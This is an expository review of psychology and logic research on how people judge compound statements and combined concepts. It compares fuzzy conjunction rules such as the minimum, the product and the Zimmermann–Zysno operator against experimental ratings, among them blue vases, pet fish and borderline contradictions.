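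Other people who use the operator tend to leave out such reservations. *On Appropriate Selection of Fuzzy Aggregation Operators in Medical Decision Support System* (2013), a paper on software that helps doctors decide, describes compensatory procedures, including this operator, as "adequate models for human aggregation procedures in decision environments".

### Support for the product and the minimum

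Other experimenters asked people how true a compound statement was, and they reached different conclusions. The psychologist Gregg Oden published one such study in 1977, using statements about birds and furniture. *A Multiple Definitions Model of Classification Into Fuzzy Categories* (Gruenenfelder, 2019) reports that Oden found the product generally predicted the ratings better than the minimum. For a minority of the participants, an average fitted the "and" statements better than either. Oden also pointed out that the minimum makes more intuitive sense than the product in some situations.

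In a Japanese study, *合成命題におけるファジィ論理* (roughly, "Fuzzy logic in compound propositions"), Yamashita and Yamashita (1989) had 30 people judge how true single propositions were and how true conjunctions of two to five of them were. The minimum came closest to people's judgements at every length. Longer conjunctions separate possible rules for combining the ratings better than pairs do. If four of five propositions are true to degree 0.8 and the fifth to degree 0.2, the average is 0.68, the minimum is 0.2 and the product is 0.08.

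However, the judgements tended to be somewhat lower than the minimum. Yamashita and Yamashita take this as a sign that people respond to all the propositions, as the product rule implies, and not only to the weakest. But averaging over judges who disagree about which proposition is the weakest could also produce some of the shortfall.

The minimum also held up when the same psychologists changed the subject matter in *Fuzzy Logical Models of Subjective Conjunctions*. One experiment, with 29 people, used statements about class membership and about scenes. Another, with 34 people, used artificial statements about classes and about parts and wholes. The minimum was the best approximation overall, whatever the type of statement.

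### Refitting the 1980 ratings

If the Zimmermann–Zysno operator describes how people think, it should at least beat equally simple formulas on the ratings that its inventors collected. Gediga, Düntsch and Adams-Webber (2004), in *On the direct scaling approach of eliciting aggregated fuzzy information*, checked this. They fitted four formulas, each with a single adjustable number, to the two sets of ratings from 1980:

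- the Zimmermann–Zysno operator;
- a weighted average of the *lower* and the *higher* degree, whichever criterion each belongs to;
- a weighted average of the Łukasiewicz rule and its dual, $\min(1, x + y)$;
- the product raised to a power, $(xy)^k$, which they call the *rescaled product*.

The table gives the share of the variation in the overall ratings that each formula explains. The last two columns show the results of applying the formulas fitted to the tile ratings to the two chatbot answers from the first section. Answer X has 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for clarity, and answer Y has 0.55 for both.

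| Formula | Value fitted to the tile ratings | Explained, tiles | Explained, verbal descriptions | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann–Zysno | $\gamma = 0.59$ | 92.5% | 91.7% | **0.56** | 0.54 |
| Lower and higher degree | 0.33 on the higher | 94.2% | 92.4% | 0.50 | **0.55** |
| Łukasiewicz and its dual | 0.40 on the dual | 93.1% | 67.6% | **0.52** | 0.46 |
| Rescaled product | $k = 0.49$ | 87.2% | 93.9% | 0.52 | **0.55** |

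The operator does slightly worse than the weighted average of the lower and higher degree on both sets, and on the verbal descriptions the rescaled product does better than both. Gediga and colleagues find this last result the most interesting because the rescaled product contains no "or" component. It could describe someone who multiplies the degrees but whose ratings are stretched at the low end.

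The fitted numbers aren't stable either, so they aren't constants of human judgement. Between the tiles and the verbal descriptions, $\gamma$ falls from 0.59 to 0.46, and the weight on the higher degree falls from 0.33 to 0.08.

The two best formulas for the tiles differ in fit by only about one percentage point, but one ranks Y above X and the other ranks X above Y. Ratings like these can't show which answer people would prefer unless the objects include enough uneven pairs to separate the formulas. Adding parameters doesn't solve the problem. Vesa Niskanen used the same ratings in 2002 to compare several decision algorithms and got much better fits, but each algorithm has at least three parameters, and Gediga and colleagues suspect overfitting.

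One alternative is to estimate the interaction directly instead of choosing among named operators. *Using fuzzy set theoretic techniques to identify preference rules from interactions* (1995) takes this approach, with a linear model that includes an interaction term:

$$a + bx + cy + dxy.$$

The product, the average and the product's dual are special cases of this model, with $d$ equal to 1, 0 and −1 respectively. Estimating $d$ shows whether a high degree on one criterion makes the other matter more, as with "and", or less, as with "or". The minimum isn't a special case, so fitting the model can't show whether people use the minimum.

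The refit leaves the Zimmermann–Zysno operator as one of several formulas that summarize the 1980 ratings reasonably well. It still has some practical appeal for an engineer who wants a single adjustable setting between "and" and "or". The claim that people actually combine criteria in this way gets little support from the fact that the operator fits. (Douven later included it in a test on combined concepts.)

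### Group averages and individuals

Gediga and colleagues also ran their own experiment. Sixty students at Brock University in Canada used a slider to rate how circular shapes were, ranging from a circle to a line, and how green colors were. They then rated all 48 combinations of six shapes and eight colors as green circles. Another 25 students did the same with red. None of the traditional t-norms fitted the ratings.

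The best-fitting formula depended on whether the researchers averaged the ratings first. In the green group, the Zimmermann–Zysno operator and the rescaled product each explained 97% of the variation in mean ratings, while the weighted average of the lower and higher degree explained 81%. When the researchers fitted the formulas to each person separately, the weighted average explained 50% and the other two explained about 45%.

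Averaging removes noise, so all the percentages are much higher for the means. The minimum has a sharp kink where the two degrees are equal, but if each person's kink is in a slightly different place, averaging their ratings produces a smooth curve. Gediga and colleagues therefore suspect that smooth formulas, such as the product and the Zimmermann–Zysno operator, have an advantage when fitted to means. They recommend the rescaled product for describing a group's mean ratings and the weighted average of the lower and higher degree for describing one person's ratings. Zysno and Zimmermann fitted their operator to means in 1980, so its good fit doesn't show that any one participant used it.

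People may also differ in which rule they use. Gruenenfelder looked for such differences in an experiment where students rated statements such as "A person is middle-aged at both 33 and 57" on a scale from 1 to 6. Some statements added a third age halfway between the other two. If the added age is the most clearly middle-aged of the three, someone who averages will find the longer statement truer. Someone who treats it as a logical conjunction won't, since an extra condition can't make a conjunction truer.

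Of the 44 students whose ratings allowed this comparison, 17 rated the longer statements higher and 27 didn't. For pairs of ages close together, the 17 gave the longer statements a mean rating of 3.18, well above the 2.39 they gave the less true half. The 27 gave mean ratings of 2.51 and 2.40, which is close to what the minimum rule predicts. A single parameter fitted to all 44 would suggest mild compensation, but most of them compensated very little and the rest a good deal.

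### Wording and stimuli

Zimmermann's idea of merging connectives would suggest that wording explains the difference. Yamashita and Yamashita asked about conjunctions and found the minimum, while Zysno and Zimmermann avoided "and" and found compensation. But the studies also used different objects, people and scales. To isolate the wording, one would have to show one group of people the same tiles and ask some of them whether a tile is solid *and* well shaped, and the others how good it is overall.

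Copeland and Proudfoot (2003), in *The Conjunction Fallacy*, argue on philosophical grounds that "and" needn't be strict. If one statement is completely false and another completely true, they reason, the two together are still partly true, so a conjunction may be truer than its weaker half. The Aachen students didn't judge categories this way, since they gave a nail a zero as a metallic container even though it is perfectly metallic. The argument is more convincing for a request than for a description. Copeland and Proudfoot quote an example from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington, in which someone asks for a red and small ball, or the closest available. One ball is perfectly red and borderline small, and the other is borderline on both. The minimum rule makes them equally good, but the first is plainly the better one to bring. The product also favors the first ball, and it never exceeds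 the minimum, so the example counts against the minimum rule but doesn't show that people compensate in the stronger sense.

Gediga and colleagues varied the instructions somewhat. One group compared each figure with a picture of a green disk, another with the sentence "It is a green circle", and a third with a picture plus text. Seven ratings differed significantly between the groups in the green version of the experiment and none did in the red version, so it made little difference whether people compared the figures with words or with an image. But all three groups were judging how well a figure matched a target, which is different from judging how good something is.

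The choice of stimuli seems to explain more. In the mean ratings for green, 13 of the 48 combinations had the perfect shape, the perfect color or both, and all 13 got a combined rating above the lower of their two single ratings. Of the other 35, which were imperfect on both criteria, 32 got a combined rating below the lower single rating. For example, the roundest ellipse scored 49% as a circle. It scored 60% as a green circle when it was perfect green, but only 43% when its color scored 53% as green. The same people's ratings therefore look compensatory for some figures and stricter than the minimum for others.

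The rescaled product accounts for this pattern neatly. The fitted power for green was about 2/3. If $x$ is the lower degree and $y$ the higher one, then

$$(xy)^{2/3} > x \quad\text{exactly when}\quad y^2 > x.$$

A shape with a degree of 0.49 thus gets a combined score above 0.49 only if its color has a degree above 0.70. For 45 of the 48 combinations, applying this condition to the mean single ratings correctly predicts whether the combined rating is above or below the minimum.

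This may help reconcile the earlier studies. Experimenters will tend to find compensation if their objects are mostly excellent on one criterion and mediocre on the other, and ratings below the minimum if their objects are mediocre on both. There is a hint of this in the Aachen ratings. The four objects rated below the minimum there (a pram, a press, a book wrapper and a garden swing) all had degrees of about 0.5 or lower on both criteria, while none of the 11 objects with a higher degree on either criterion was rated below the minimum.

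In some cases, though, the two degrees aren't enough to predict the judgment. Suppose a person finds 40 and 60 equally good examples of middle age. The statements "middle-aged at both 35 and 40" and "middle-aged at both 35 and 60" then combine the same two degrees. In an earlier experiment with 23 usable participants, Gruenenfelder compared pairs of statements matched in this way. The mean rating was 3.09 when the two ages were close together and 2.44 when they were far apart. The less true half of the statement had a mean rating of 2.67 in both cases. Gruenenfelder suggests that people have many sharp definitions of middle age in mind, such as 42 to 54 or 44 to 62, and judge a statement by the share of definitions that include both ages. A definition that includes 35 and 60 must also include 40, but one that includes 35 and 40 may end before 60. The minimum, the product, the average and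 the Zimmermann–Zysno operator use only the two degrees, so they must give both statements the same score.

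## Judging combined concepts such as "blue vase"

### The guppy

A guppy is a very typical pet fish, but not a typical pet or a typical fish. Osherson and Smith (1981) used this example in *On the adequacy of prototype theory as a theory of concepts* to argue that fuzzy set theory can't describe how people combine concepts. If a guppy rates 0.5 as a pet and 0.6 as a fish, the minimum rule gives it 0.5 as a pet fish, but intuitively it should get something like 0.9.

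Another t-norm wouldn't help, because no t-norm exceeds the minimum. An average wouldn't help either, since it never exceeds the higher of the two degrees. The Zimmermann–Zysno operator can exceed both degrees, but it gives the guppy only 0.8 even at $\gamma = 1$, where it is an "or".

Osherson and Smith relied on intuition, and the effect was hard to find in ratings. Chater, Lyon and Myers (1990), in *Why Are Conjunctive Categories Overextended?*, had people rate items as members of single categories, such as pets and birds, and a week later as members of combined categories, such as "pets which are also birds". An item got a higher rating for the combined category than for both single categories only 3% of the time.

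### Overextension

A milder failure is much more common. The psychologist James Hampton asked 36 people which of 43 activities were sports and which were games. Four weeks later, the same people judged which were "sports which are games" or "games which are sports" (recounted in Hampton 2017, in *Compositionality and Concepts*). In this line of research, most of the people who had called chess a game but not a sport later accepted it as a sport which is a game. Hampton calls it *overextension* when someone places a thing in a combined category after rejecting it from one of the parts.

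No t-norm predicts that a person will accept a combination but reject one of its parts. Suppose a person says yes to any degree above 0.5, and chess has a degree of 0.9 as a game and 0.4 as a sport. Every t-norm gives the combination 0.4 or less, which predicts a no. The geometric mean gives 0.6, which predicts a yes.

Random changes of mind between sessions can explain less than half of the overextensions in a controlled experiment by Chater and colleagues. They proved that if people apply strict logic but change their answers at random, they should overextend exactly as often as they *underextend*, which means accepting a thing in both parts but rejecting it from the combination. In their first experiment, which had only eight usable participants, 15.6% of responses were overextensions and 2.9% were underextensions. They then added a control group that judged only the single categories,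 twice, and the researchers combined that group's second set of answers by strict logic. This produced 5.4% overextensions and 4.2% underextensions, compared with 12.0% and 3.1% for people who judged the combined categories directly.

Hampton also collected graded ratings, from −3 for something clearly outside a category to +3 for a typical member. In three experiments with phrases such as "a tool that is also a weapon", a formula with an interaction term predicted the mean ratings for the combinations from those for the parts, with a correlation of about 0.97. Hampton suggests in *Conceptual Combinations and Fuzzy Logic* that the geometric mean may be the best approximation. Items clearly outside one category were clearly outside the combination, and items on the borderline of both categories were on the borderline of the combination. The product rule gets the borderline items wrong, because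 it turns two degrees of 0.5 into 0.25. Hampton later cautioned that each item's mean in the 1988 data came from only 10 people, so the exact shape of the formula remains uncertain.

### Why people overextend

The geometric mean explains chess but not the guppy, because it also never exceeds the higher of the two degrees. Hampton's explanation for the guppy is that people merge the typical features of both categories into a new description and drop the features that clash, rather than combining two degrees. Pets are typically warm and cuddly, and fish typically live in a river, lake or ocean. A pet fish has neither of these features, but it has an owner who feeds it, and people know that it lives in a tank. A guppy matches this new description better than it matches either of the original ones.

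Some of Hampton's later data are hard to explain in any other way. In one group, 74% of people said that a tree house is a dwelling, and in a second group, 20% said that it isn't a building. Everyone in a third group accepted it as "a dwelling that is not a building", although an average of the first two figures can't exceed 74%.

Chater and colleagues proposed instead that people become more lenient as the number of requirements grows, just as a house hunter with many criteria has to compromise on some. They tested this with triples such as "a food, a plant, and a flavoring". When people combined all three categories themselves, 10.2% of their judgments were overextensions. When people combined only two and the experimenters added the third by strict logic, the figure was 4.6%.

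If people are lenient because good candidates are scarce, they should become stricter when there are plenty. Hampton (1996), in *Conjunctions of Visually Based Categories*, tested this with colored letters and cartoon faces. For some participants, he added 14 clear examples of the combined category to the 29 standard pictures, so that about half the pictures belonged to it. These participants were no stricter about the standard pictures than the others were, and they accepted more of the standard faces. The compromise explanation could still be right, but only if people relax their standards automatically, however many good examples there are.

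Using pictures also avoided a possible problem with verbal examples. Given the word "chess", people might think of a tournament in one session and a game at the kitchen table in the other, whereas a picture stays the same. People overextended combinations such as "happy child" in all four of Hampton's experiments with faces. With letters, he found a clear excess of overextensions for combinations such as "blue A" in only two of the four. Overextension therefore seems to be weakest for simple combinations of color and shape.

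### Whether the objection misreads fuzzy set theory

Psychologists who studied concepts largely abandoned fuzzy logic in the early 1980s. In their edited book *Concepts and fuzzy logic* (2011), Belohlavek and Klir argue that the critics had misunderstood fuzzy logic. An earlier paper in the same dispute is *Concepts and fuzzy sets: Misunderstandings, misconceptions, and oversights* (2009).

One alleged mistake is confusing how typical a thing is of a category with how far it belongs to it. An ostrich is an unusual bird, but it is fully a bird. Douven agrees with this criticism, and says Osherson and Smith wrongly assumed that fuzzy logic must make degree of membership depend only on distance from the typical case. A guppy may likewise be an unusual fish, but its degree of membership in the category "fish" is surely 1. The minimum rule then makes it a pet fish to exactly the degree that it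 is a pet, which is not absurd. If it still seems a better example of a pet fish than of a pet, that may be because it is more typical of pet fish than of pets.

This answers the guppy example well, but it doesn't work for chess. The participants in Hampton's and Chater's experiments gave yes-or-no answers about whether things belonged to a category, and those answers showed overextension. The participants in Chater's second experiment didn't rate typicality at all.

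Typicality and membership may also be difficult to separate in practice. If a letter is clearly an H, how typical an H it is shouldn't affect whether it counts as a "red H". Hampton's fourth experiment tested this with letters that were clearly one shape but between red and orange in color. Nine participants more often accepted the letters whose shape they had rated as more typical, and only one showed the opposite pattern. When the color was clear and the shape was doubtful, the typicality of the color had no such effect, with participants split eight to nine. In the later chapter, Hampton illustrates the finding with a typical red that makes up for a doubtful H, but in the experiment typicality mattered only for shape.

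The other part of the reply is that fuzzy set theory doesn't depend on the minimum rule. As Douven notes, Belohlavek and Klir accept that researchers may have to find the best rule for each context by experiment. This is true, so a counterexample to the minimum rule doesn't refute the whole theory. But overextension counts against every t-norm, so a fuzzy set theorist who wants to describe these judgments has to give up the principle that a combination is never truer than any of its parts.

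Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype theory and compositionality*, reached the opposite conclusion from Belohlavek and Klir. They argued that many of Osherson and Smith's problems are intrinsic to fuzzy set theory and mostly disappear under a different logic. In their alternative, as in Gruenenfelder's model of middle age, an item's degree of membership is the share of acceptable sharp boundaries that include it. This approach doesn't permit overextension either. Any set of boundaries that counts chess as both a sport and a game also counts it as a sport, so the share for the combination can't exceed the share for "sport".

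### Douven's blue vases

Douven's 2021 experiment used the phrase "blue vase" to test far more rules than the earlier studies had. Douven took the degrees for "blue" and "vase" from earlier studies, so they were fixed before the rules were fitted.

The method for calculating those degrees resembles Kamp and Partee's approach. It uses a map of colors or shapes on which items that look more alike are closer together. People mark which examples are typical of each concept, which gives a region of typical blues, a region of typical greens, and so on. The researcher picks one point from each region and assigns every item to the concept whose point is nearest. This creates a sharp border between blue and green, but its position depends on the points chosen. An item's degree of blueness is the share of possible choices that classify it as blue. For example, four concepts with two typical points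 each give 16 possible choices, and an item assigned to the first concept under 8 of them belongs to it to degree 0.5.

A suitable map of colors already existed. For shapes, Douven built a map of 49 shapes from more than 1,000 people's ratings of how similar pairs of containers looked. In both studies, the calculated degrees closely matched people's direct judgments of how blue a color was or to what degree a shape was a vase.

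For the new experiment, Douven showed the 49 shapes in ten colors ranging from green to blue, which made 490 items. The analysis covers 205 people, after exclusions for reasons such as color blindness and incomplete answers. Each person saw 60 items chosen at random and used a slider to show how strongly they agreed that each one represented a blue vase. About 25 people rated each item.

Douven then computed a combined degree for every item under 15 different rules and measured how well each rule predicted the ratings. The statistical model let each person's ratings be any linear function of the combined degree, so a rule didn't score worse merely because people avoided the ends of the slider. R² is the share of the variation in the ratings that a model explains. The last row of the table is a formula that Douven derived from the ratings. The four columns on the right show the combined degree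 that each rule gives an item with the stated degrees of blue and vase.

| Rule | R² | Blue 0.89, vase 0.78 | Blue 0.78, vase 0.89 | Blue 1, vase 0 | Blue 0, vase 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Product | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Zimmermann–Zysno, $\gamma = 0.89$ | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
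| Fitted formula | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.03 |

The six t-norms without an adjustable parameter had R² values from 0.33 (the drastic product) to 0.42. The average belongs to a family of operators that ranges from the minimum to the plain average, and the best fit was at the plain average. Zimmermann and Zysno's operator fit best of the 15, but with a parameter value that puts it close to "or". It seems unlikely that anyone reads "blue vase" as "blue or a vase", so this value is probably a by-product of the fitting rather than a sign of what people mean.

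Most of the t-norms with a parameter did no better than 0.46. Douven reports 0.56 for one of them, Weber's, but this figure is hard to believe. At the fitted setting, Weber's formula never differs from the Łukasiewicz rule by more than about 0.03, and that rule explains only 0.42.

Douven also fitted two models that use no "and" operator. One treats blueness and vasehood as separate predictors whose effects add up, and it reached an R² of 0.81. The other includes their interaction and reached 0.82. The second model gives the fitted formula, where $b$ is the degree of blue and $v$ the degree of vase:

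$$\frac{57.16\,b + 2.04\,v + 12.39\,bv}{71.59}.$$

One of Douven's items has a blue degree of 0.89 and a vase degree of 0.78. The three terms in the numerator are then 50.87, 1.59 and 8.60. Their sum is 61.06, and dividing it by 71.59 gives 0.85. This is higher than 0.78, and no t-norm allows a result above the smaller of the two degrees.

The comparison with 0.78 does depend on the scale. Dividing by 71.59 assigns 1 to the model's predicted rating for a perfect blue vase and 0 to its predicted rating for an item that is neither blue nor a vase, such as a green bowl. The score of 0.85 means that the item is 85% of the way from the lower prediction to the higher. Those predictions are only about 72 points apart on a 100-point slider. The division rightly corrects for this if people avoid the ends of the slider, but it makes the scores too high if they have reservations about even the best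 of these stylized vases. The metallic containers in the Aachen experiment raised the same difficulty.

### Unequal weights or a different "and"

Most of the gap between 0.64 and 0.82 arises because the item's higher degree was the one for color, so the gap is not proof that people combine concepts in a way that no known fuzzy operator captures. If the two degrees are swapped, so that the item is blue to degree 0.78 and a vase to degree 0.89, the fitted formula gives 0.77 instead of 0.85, which is slightly below the minimum of the two degrees.

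Color dominated the ratings to a surprising extent. Under the fitted formula, a perfectly blue bowl is a blue vase to degree 0.80, while a perfect vase in green is one to degree 0.03. All 15 rules in the comparison treat the two degrees alike, so they must give the blue bowl and the green vase the same score, and none of them could have fitted these ratings well.

Douven tested this point in a footnote. Zimmermann and Zysno had mentioned in 1980 that their operator could give the two criteria different weights that sum to 2. With a weight of 1.63 for blueness and 0.37 for vasehood, and $\gamma = 0.956$, R² rises from 0.64 to 0.80. Unequal weights account for 0.16 of the 0.18 gap in R² between the ordinary operator and the best model.

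The remaining 0.02 isn't clearly due to the form of "and" either. The models with separate predictors give each participant separate weights for color and shape, while the operator models give each participant a single slope. Part of the advantage may come from this extra flexibility.

Douven concludes that weighting the two concepts differently isn't enough and that the model also needs an interaction term. The interaction is highly significant, but with about 12,300 ratings even a small effect would be. Turning a bowl into a vase adds about 14 points to the predicted rating if the object is perfectly blue, but only 2 if it is green. This is what one would expect if people take the phrase as some kind of "and", since the shape hardly matters when the color is already wrong. However, adding the term raises R² only from 0.81 to 0.82.

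The experiment is therefore good evidence against any rule that gives "blue" and "vase" equal importance. It is much weaker evidence about the minimum or the product themselves. Douven remarks that all the operators could take weights, but reports a weighted fit only for Zimmermann and Zysno's operator. A weighted product might have done nearly as well, or it might have failed badly on the blue bowls because it would still give them zero.

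### How far one pair of concepts generalizes

Douven suggests that color mattered more than shape because the colors on the screen were real while the vases were stylized, and because real vases come in many shapes that look nothing like the ones in the experiment. If so, photographs of vases might have produced quite different weights. Measurement error may also partly explain the low weight for shape. The vase degrees were calculated from other people's judgments of gray shapes, and any error in them would make shape look less important than it was. But the calculated degrees had predicted the judgments of more than 500 people very well, so error alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

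The closest comparison is the green-circle study by Gediga and colleagues. Formulas that treat color and shape alike fitted its mean ratings almost perfectly, so color can't have dominated as it did with the vases. Even the study's best formula explained only half of the variation in individual ratings, so the low figures for the t-norms in Douven's study aren't unusual. However, giving color more weight improves the fit in Douven's study by an unusual amount.

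Hampton's verbal categories also differ from the blue vases in that things clearly outside one category stayed outside the combination, like the nail in the Aachen experiment. A formula that gives a blue bowl a score of 0.80 as a blue vase would fit those data poorly.

Douven acknowledges that the result concerns a single pair of concepts. To Douven's knowledge, the color map and the container map were the only two readily available to researchers. Douven adds that it would be "hugely surprising" if the operators that failed here worked well for nearly all other concepts. That seems right for the unweighted operators, because there is no reason to expect two concepts to matter equally in general. But a weighted version of an existing operator did well, which makes the point less convincing as an argument that each pair needs its own kind of formula.

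Hampton's first experiment with letters, which used the same range of colors from blue to green, suggests that a sharper boundary gives a concept more influence. On average, only 9% of people disagreed with the majority about whether a letter was blue or green, against 16% about whether it was an A or an H, and color was by far the better predictor of who accepted a letter as a "blue A", for example. The faces in the second experiment didn't fit this pattern. People were about equally divided over whether a face was happy or sad (24%) and whether it was an adult or a child (25%), yet they overextended age considerably more often than emotion.

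## Judging whether several conditions all hold

The experiment with blue vases concerned two properties of one object, whereas the sentence "All of the students are tall" applies one property to several people. The minimum rule fits people's judgments of such sentences well, but neither it nor any other t-norm fit their judgments of the vases well. A plaintiff must likewise prove every element of a legal claim, yet most people who judge such claims seem to average across the elements.

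### Vague sentences about several things

Cremers and Kalvelyte (2024), in *An Empirical Comparison of Semantics for Quantified Vague Sentences*, recruited 295 people online. Each person saw one of 12 adjectives, such as "tall", "expensive" or "spicy", and eight items it might describe. For "tall", the items were students whose heights were on the screen. Participants first used sliders to rate how well the adjective applied to each item, then rated four sentences about some of the same items. The sentences contained "all", "some", "none", "two" or "three", or named two or three items joined by "and". The researchers excluded ten people who got clear cases backwards and three who left most of the sliders untouched.

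Cremers and Kalvelyte had each person's ratings of the single items, so they could calculate what each rule predicted for that person. Someone who finds student A tall to degree 0.8 and student B tall to degree 0.6 should rate "Students A and B are tall" at 0.6 under the minimum rule, 0.48 under the product rule and 0.4 under the Łukasiewicz rule. For "some" and "none" they used each rule's own "or". They compared the rules' errors only on sentences designed to be borderline, since the rules barely differ on clear cases. Their baseline was a constant prediction of 0.5, which they call chance.

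The minimum rule had the lowest error. The other two did worse than chance on some kinds of sentence, including those that joined three items with "and". All three rules did equally well on sentences that joined two items. Cremers and Kalvelyte conclude that earlier studies of simple two-part conjunctions couldn't have distinguished between the rules.

The choice of items made that tie nearly inevitable. Each borderline two-part sentence paired a borderline item with one that was clearly tall or clearly not tall. If the clear item has a degree of exactly 1, every t-norm returns the borderline item's degree, and if it has a degree of exactly 0, every t-norm returns 0. The borderline sentences with "all" are more informative because they covered two borderline items plus one or two clear ones. If the borderline items have degrees of 0.5 and the others 1, the minimum is 0.5, the product is 0.25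 and the Łukasiewicz rule gives 0. With three items, small doubts about the clear ones also add up. Degrees of 0.5, 0.85 and 0.85 have a minimum of 0.5 and a product of 0.36, while the Łukasiewicz rule gives 0.2.

The results for "two" and "three" depend on how one translates these words into formulas. Cremers and Kalvelyte read "two" as "at least two" and warn that other choices might have changed the results. The result for "and" doesn't have this problem. A bigger limitation is that they compared only three t-norms and a constant, and didn't test an average. The experiment therefore shows that the minimum is the best of these three rules, but not that people give the weakest item all the weight. They have published the data, so an average would be easy to test.

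### One threshold or several

If people do follow the minimum rule here, they may be thinking in degrees of truth and taking the lowest one, or they may think "tall" is simply true or false of each person but be unsure where the boundary lies. Cremers and Kalvelyte show that both ways of thinking would produce the same ratings.

Take two students, Clara and Dan, and imagine ten equally likely heights at which "tall" might begin. Clara is above eight of them and Dan is above six. Clara therefore has a probability of 0.8 of being tall, and Dan has one of 0.6. Since Clara is the taller of the two, the six thresholds that Dan passes are among the eight that she passes. Both of them pass in exactly six cases out of ten, so the probability that both are tall is 0.6, the lower of the two. If the unknown threshold is $\theta$ and the heights are $h_C$ and $h_D$, the argument is

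$$P(h_C > \theta \text{ and } h_D > \theta) = P(\min(h_C, h_D) > \theta) = \min\big(P(h_C > \theta),\, P(h_D > \theta)\big).$$

The same reasoning applies to the other sentences. All members of a group are tall if the shortest is, and at least one is tall if the tallest is. At least two are tall if the second tallest is, so that sentence takes the second-highest degree. The minimum rule and its corresponding rule for "or" give the same result.

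The derivation assumes that the adjective concerns a single dimension, that the same threshold applies to everything the sentence describes, and that the only uncertainty is about where that threshold is. Cremers and Kalvelyte argue that their experiment met all three assumptions, except possibly for the adjective "safe". The participants saw the exact measurements, so they had no reason to be unsure about anyone's height.

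If the sentence is instead "Clara is tall and rich", Clara might be above eight of ten equally likely thresholds for "tall" and six of ten for "rich". If the two thresholds are independent, there are 100 equally likely combinations, and she passes both in 8 × 6 = 48 of them. The probability is therefore 0.48, the product of 0.8 and 0.6. Someone who takes the minimum of two degrees of truth would still answer 0.6. An experiment on conjunctions of unrelated adjectives could therefore separate the two explanations, but Cremers and Kalvelyte leave it for future work. A result between 0.48 and 0.6 would be harder to interpret, because a person who is lenient about "tall" may also be lenient about "rich", and this correlation would move the probability from the product toward the minimum.

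Judging whether a chatbot's answer is accurate and clear is more like judging whether Clara is tall and rich than judging whether several students are tall. The students are all judged against the same threshold, so evidence for the minimum rule from sentences of that kind only weakly supports using the rule across different criteria.

The two explanations are also compatible. Cremers and Kalvelyte suggest that people may use the minimum as a shortcut, because calculating the probability that all the conditions hold requires keeping track of how they depend on each other, whereas taking the minimum requires only the degree to which each one holds.

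### When the degrees aren't enough

One argument against degrees of truth applies to every rule that combines statements using only their degrees. Suppose Jim is exactly borderline, so that "Jim is tall" and "Jim is not tall" both have a degree of 0.5, and Tim is slightly shorter than Jim. Compare "Tim is tall and Jim is tall" with "Tim is tall and Jim is not tall". Both sentences combine the same pair of degrees, so any such rule must give them the same value. But the second sentence seems plainly false, since Tim is shorter. On the threshold account, it is false, because no threshold is both below Tim's height and above Jim's.

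The argument relies on intuition rather than ratings. Defenders of degrees, such as the philosopher John MacFarlane, reply that the second sentence sounds bad because it can never be true to a high degree, so nobody would have reason to assert it. But if "and" takes the minimum, "Mary is tall and not tall" can't be true to a high degree either, and many people accept sentences like it.

Philosophers call statements such as "he is tall and not tall", said of a borderline case, *borderline contradictions*. Suppose the degree of "not tall" is 1 minus the degree of "tall". For a person who is tall to degree 0.5, the minimum t-norm then gives the statement 0.5 and the product gives it 0.25, while the Łukasiewicz t-norm gives zero for everyone. If people are instead unsure where a fixed threshold for "tall" lies, the probability that someone is both tall and not tall is also zero.

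In 2011 Alxatib and Pelletier, in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, showed 76 students a picture of five men in a police line-up and asked whether various statements about them were true or false, with "can't tell" as a third option. The responses for the man who was 5′11″ were:

| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
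| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |

Of the 34 students who said it was true that he was "tall and not tall", 11 had called both halves of the statement false, and only one had called both halves true. Those 11 are a problem for nearly every rule considered so far. Suppose people say "true" whenever a statement's degree of truth is above some cut-off. If both halves are below the cut-off, so are their minimum, product, average and even maximum.

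Alxatib and Pelletier explain these answers by a change in what "tall" means. Suppose there are three acceptable cut-offs for "tall", at 177, 180 and 182 cm. On a strict reading, a man is tall only if he is above all three, and on a lenient reading he is tall if he is above any of them. A 179 cm man is tall only on the lenient reading. Listeners normally prefer the strict reading because it is more informative, so they deny that he is tall. They also deny that he is not tall, because on the strict reading he would have to be below all three cut-offs. Nobody can be both strictly tall and strictly not tall, so when listeners hear "tall and not tall" they switch to the lenient readings, which are both true of a man in the middle. If this is right, the degree that people assign to a description on its own may not be the degree they use when it is part of a longer one.

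Other researchers have proposed different mechanisms. Égré derives the pattern from noisy mental representations of height and a shifting criterion for applying the word. Blutner, Pothos and Bruza, in *A quantum probability perspective on borderline vagueness*, extend the analysis with a quantum probability model. In a later paper with Pagin and Sauerland, Alxatib proposes a theory close to fuzzy logic in which the value of an "and" sentence depends on more than the actual degrees of its parts.

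Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, let people answer on a scale, which is a fairer test of degrees. 149 students saw seven pairs of a circle and a square, from far apart in the first pair to touching in the last. Each student rated one sentence, such as "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square", from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree) for all seven pairs.

If a rating of 1 stands for a degree of 0 and a rating of 7 for a degree of 1, agreement should peak at 4 under the minimum rule, at 2.5 under the product rule and at 1 under the Łukasiewicz rule. The average rule predicts a 4 for every pair, because a degree and its complement always average 0.5. Mean agreement was just above 2 for the first and last pairs and peaked at 4.1 for the third, so the minimum rule appears to fit almost perfectly.

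It fits individual students' ratings much less well. Their highest ratings averaged 5.3, more than half of them gave at least one 6 or 7, and the most common highest rating was 7. They disagreed about which pair was borderline, so averaging their ratings flattened the peaks and brought the mean down to about 4. Gediga and colleagues found a similar problem with fitting rules to mean ratings.

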